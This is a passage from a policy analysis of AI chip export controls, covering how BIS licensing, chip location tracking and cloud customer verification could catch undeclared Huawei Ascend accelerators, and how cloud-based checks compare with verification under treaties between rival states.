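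Applying for that license could be awkward, because an honest total would tell BIS that the neocloud uses 400 Ascend 910Cs, which BIS presumes were made or transferred illegally. According to Crowell & Moring, the usual license exceptions do not solve this problem, and the company would need a separate waiver. A license for the H100s would therefore leave the neocloud at legal risk for using the Ascends. Some operators may prefer to leave the Ascends out of the total and hope that nobody notices.

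Nvidia probably wouldn't notice the Ascends, because Fleet Intelligence doesn't monitor Huawei's chips and would report at most 500 H100s working for the customer. An auditor walking through the building would see them, and anyone who read the full customer contract would learn about them. BIS could make honest reporting more likely by stating in the final rule that Ascends count and that declaring them will not by itself lead to a penalty.

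### How published work compares the two approaches

Researchers who study cloud companies and researchers who study treaties tend to prefer different checks. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim and colleagues, treats cloud companies as intermediaries in AI regulation. Besides security and record keeping, it assesses whether they could verify customers' identities, account for the computing power customers use and classify their computing jobs. Google could plausibly do all of this in Malaysia, but nobody could do it for the developer in Shenzhen, because each task requires a provider separate from the customer.

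Heim and colleagues also discuss how to regulate cloud companies and how governments could coordinate. Both questions are decisive for the Malaysian neocloud and Huawei's Thai region, where the provider has the information but may have reasons to withhold it.

Ansari's 2026 taxonomy rates both customer verification and software-based location tracking as near-term. These ratings measure technical readiness, so they give no reason to prefer either approach when the provider or chip designer refuses to cooperate.

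The cloud has a much smaller role in work on agreements between rival states. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification but do not include customer verification as a separate layer, and Scher and Thiergart rely mainly on inspectors. The reason seems to be that a government can punish a domestic cloud company for falsifying its customer list but cannot rely on a list from a company that a rival government protects.

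US policy briefly had a way to combine both kinds of check. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS created authorizations for approved data centers that set conditions on access and security and limited where some operators could place their computing power. Holland & Knight reports that the November 2026 rule removed the data-center program and most of the rest of the Diffusion Rule. BIS had said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, so there is little evidence of how well the combination would have worked.

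The June 2026 amendment containing the Chip Security Act would allow a looser combination of the two checks, in which Commerce keeps a record of each exported accelerator's location and "current end-user." This record would work well for 400 TPUs that a Chinese-owned company rents for a year. It would be much harder to maintain for GPUs that a neocloud rents by the hour, since one chip could have a dozen users in a day. Commerce could solve this by recording each chip's operator and requiring the operator to report only its larger customers.
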